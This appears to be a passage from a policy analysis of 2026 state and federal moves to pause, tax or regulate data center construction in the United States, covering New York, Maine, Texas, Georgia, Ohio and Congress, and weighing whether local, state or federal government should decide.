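A proposal in Virginia would have applied to any data center above 1 megawatt, including many that have little to do with AI. New York's order sets a higher threshold that exempts those but covers nearly every large AI project. When Hochul signed it, more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

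The next day, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that the industry feared other Democrats would copy New York. But moratorium bills had already failed in at least six states, and most governors were still hesitant in early August, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Oregon had already frozen data center development on state land, and in October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

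Ending a tax exemption makes data centers more expensive to build in a state, but does not block them. Bills to end exemptions in Connecticut and Georgia applied only to future projects, to protect companies that had already invested because of the tax break. The Connecticut bill failed. Hochul also wants to repeal New York's sales tax exemption for very large data centers, and PBS News reports that governors in some states have halted exemptions for new projects.

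Large-load laws have spread fastest, perhaps because both parties can support them without opposing data centers. The laws differ more than their similar goals suggest:

- South Dakota's applies from 10 megawatts. A data center must cover the costs of serving it even if it later leaves or uses much less power.
- Oklahoma's legislature passed a bill that applies from 75 megawatts and requires contracts of at least ten years.
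- Alabama's applies only from 150 megawatts, so it would miss many large data centers. For those it covers, the contract must also benefit the utility's other customers.
- Tennessee's requires a utility to publish a written finding, before it raises rates, that data centers did not cause the increase.

Texas went further in 2025 by requiring large customers to take part in a program to reduce demand on the grid, according to McWard. Virginia requires its utilities to offer such a program but lets customers decide whether to join.

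Siting rules mostly leave the final decision to towns and counties. Florida's 2026 law lets communities set stricter standards for large data centers or reject them. It also requires disclosure of development agreements, but only after a 12-month exemption, which may be too late for residents who want to fight a rezoning. Nebraska requires data center owners to sign a benefit agreement with affected communities and pay to dismantle the facility when it closes. Pennsylvania's governor called his state's new law the "strictest guardrails in the nation", according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

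### Maine: a veto for the sake of one town

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on data center construction. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in April 2026.

In her veto message, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate given the impacts of massive data centers in other states". But she objected that the bill made no exception for a project on the site of a paper mill that had closed in 2023, MultiState reports. When the mill closed, a town of fewer than 5,000 people lost hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue. Local officials approved the data center unanimously, and nobody came to the vote to speak for or against it.

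The best argument against a blanket state moratorium is that Maine's would have stopped a project that the neighbors apparently did not mind. But legislators could have exempted that site and kept the rest of the bill. They may get another chance to do so, since Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

### Texas: a halt that the next governor may extend

Texas matters more than any other state to the industry's plans. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect it to provide close to 30% of the data center capacity that the United States adds in 2028. (They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.)

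Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development". He then changed course in three steps, described in Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*:

1. In June 2026 he told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need.
2. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's main grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited the planned projects.
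3. On September 21 he ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state's water planning agency finished their audits.

The September order closed a large gap, because a developer that could not connect to the grid might otherwise have built its own gas plant. Such a plant needs an air permit from the environmental commission. Texas counties have very little zoning power, so a state permit may be the only one that opponents of a rural project can try to block.

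The audits cover each project's electricity and water use, effect on the community, owners and tax breaks. Abbott also told the water agency to report to local law enforcement any developers who refused to answer the audit questions, according to Lee (2026), in *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*.

An automated Texas state website kept approving data center construction permits for a month after Abbott called for a pause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*. The state then shut the site down and suspended the permits.

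President Trump called the Texas pause "a mistake" in August and predicted that data centers "could be bigger than oil" for the state, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*.

ERCOT aims to file its audit report on December 10. Abbott will still have to lift the halt on permits, and the commission will still have to approve each project. He will have only a few weeks to lift it before Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, takes office in January.

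Stanciuc reports that Hinojosa has promised a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. She and Abbott both want data centers to pay their own way and want to end their tax incentives. The main difference is that an audit could end Abbott's halt, while ending hers would require the legislature to act. Her moratorium would therefore give the industry an unusual reason to want new regulation quickly.

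The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. A freeze lasting until the end of the session would have run about eight months. Barkin and colleagues estimate that it would have lasted almost a year if developers had to wait for new laws to take effect in late summer.

### Georgia and Ohio

Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on data center construction. More than a dozen counties had already adopted local moratoriums by April 2026, according to Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026). Unlike Abbott, Bottoms has not yet had to show how her pause would work. She would probably need a new law or a state permit she could withhold.

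Georgia's Public Service Commission may have more influence over the data center boom. It regulates electricity rates, so it can make data centers pay more for power even if nobody pauses construction. Democrats won control of the commission in November for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reports.

In Ohio, campaigners proposed a state constitutional amendment that would ban construction of data centers above 25 megawatts. The limit would allow small data centers but block the large AI projects that have caused most of the controversy. An amendment is much harder for legislators to undo than an ordinary law.

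The campaign submitted its proposal to Ohio's attorney general in March 2026. To reach the November ballot, it needed 413,488 valid signatures, or 10% of the votes in the last election for governor, by July 1. The signatures also had to come from at least 44 of the state's 88 counties, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*.

The amendment did not reach the ballot. All 21 data center measures that Ohioans voted on in November were local. Those measures won heavily, so the obstacle was probably collecting so many signatures in about three months rather than persuading voters. Ohio sets no time limit for collecting amendment signatures, so the campaign could try again for November 2027.

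Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, has proposed a "conditional moratorium". It would halt projects unless they pay the full cost of utility upgrades, hire only union labor, operate openly and meet the state's environmental standards, according to Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*. Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had a plan that was stricter on paper. He promised to halt projects on his first day in office until the legislature passed new protections, including "free electricity" for nearby residents.

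The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. As Ohio shows, a pause can mean anything from a complete halt to a list of conditions, so the count is a poor guide to how many data centers these governors will block.

### What Washington has done

The Trump administration has mostly tried to get data centers built faster. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump directed federal agencies to speed up reviews and permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available for them. The administration is also helping companies connect to power plants and transmission lines, and wants to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into data centers with their own power, according to PBS News.

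Faster federal permitting helps only projects that need a federal permit. It doesn't help a developer in Texas who is waiting for a decision from the state's environmental commission, or one in Ohio who has lost a rezoning vote.

The administration has been more cautious about overriding state limits on data centers than state laws on AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws. In the same order, he told them not to target state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. That exception could allow some federal limits on state permitting, but no federal law now prevents a county from refusing a rezoning or a state from pausing its own permits.

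Members of Congress had introduced 43 bills about data centers by August 2026, and none had become law. Only 14 proposed new regulations. Bernard found that Republicans in Congress, perhaps because they are closer to the White House, were less willing than those in statehouses to address the harms of data centers, except for protecting other customers from higher electricity bills, a goal Trump has endorsed through the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

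The most drastic proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, government review of AI products before release and protection against job losses. S&P Global (2026) thinks the bill's sweep and vagueness "suggest theatrics".

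The bill also differs from state proposals in its purpose. Bernard reports that state legislation deals with data centers' use of power and water and shows almost no concern about AI itself. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to use data centers as leverage over AI, so cleaner power or quieter fans would not end their moratorium.

The bill has not passed, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Trump would almost certainly veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

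### What a halt can and cannot stop

Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned US data center capacity is in states likely to restrict data centers, Stanciuc reports. Restrictions may stop only part of that capacity, because much of it may already have permits and some restrictions will only add costs.

Barkin and colleagues made a similar estimate just before the election. They expect the country to add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would account for roughly 30 gigawatts, or 48%, of the new capacity. If the less restrictive candidates won everywhere, the figure would be 5.7 gigawatts, or 9%. Hinojosa's win brought the total much closer to the higher figure, because Texas alone accounts for more than half of the 30 gigawatts.

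Halts will affect data centers due in 2027 much less. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts planned for that year in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November. The Texas sites under construction include Stargate Frontier, at 1.8 gigawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4-gigawatt site mostly for Anthropic. A halt can still delay such a site if the site lacks a permit for a later phase or for its own power plant.

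Local moratoriums have had little effect on total construction. In September, Barkin's firm estimated that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in places with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. Most of the other projects were already protected or would not need the affected approval until after the pause. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027.

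A developer can avoid a county's halt by moving to the next county, but has to leave the state to avoid a statewide one. Investors told Axios (*Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*, 2026) that plenty of states would still accept data centers. They also expected much of the opposition to fade after the midterms, which looks less likely now. Moving is easiest for a project that has only an option on land. A project that has waited years for a grid connection may have to start again at the back of another queue, so waiting out a halt of a few months could be cheaper.

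Developers can also sue. Companies that already have permits and have spent money relying on them would probably have the strongest cases. A company with a complete application might argue that the law requires the agency to decide on it, whatever the governor says. A company that has only bought land has a weaker claim, as the developer in Lordstown, Ohio, discovered. Even if a developer wins, the lawsuit may take longer than a one-year pause.

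A pause also does not fix anything by itself. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable. If New York's one-year pause ends without new rules on water and electricity costs, residents will face the same problems as before.

### Who should decide?

The case for local control is that neighbors live with the noise, traffic and lost farmland, and know whether their town needs the money. The Maine mill town and Wilmington, Ohio, reacted to data centers in opposite ways, so a single state rule would have been wrong for at least one of them. South Dakota adopted this approach in a 2026 law that bars the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers, though a later legislature could repeal it. West Virginia, by contrast, has barred local limits.

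Local control works badly for costs that cross county lines, such as higher regional power prices. Small towns, often with one attorney and no engineer, also have to negotiate with some of the richest companies in the world. A state can set minimum terms for every town so developers can't pit towns against each other. It can also require every developer to answer questions at the same time, as Texas is doing.

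Supporters of federal control make similar arguments about states. Power markets cross state lines, and states compete to offer tax breaks that many of them now regret. If AI is as important to national security as the administration believes, letting a few governors decide how much of it the country can run is also risky. But federal control could also be used to stop construction, as Sanders wants. People who favor it because they like the current president's policy would also be subject to the next president's policy.

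The strongest case is for leaving land use to towns, electricity rates and water to states, and interstate power markets to Washington, which is close to the present system. The biggest weakness of that system is that a state can do little about regional power prices, so better federal rules for those markets would probably help households more than a federal takeover of zoning.

Pollsters have mostly asked what government should do about data centers, not which level of government should do it, so polls give only indirect evidence of who the public wants to decide. Majorities have favored caution by local governments, a temporary ban in Ohio and limits on the number of new data centers. Many people may therefore want the decision made by whichever level of government is most likely to block new data centers.
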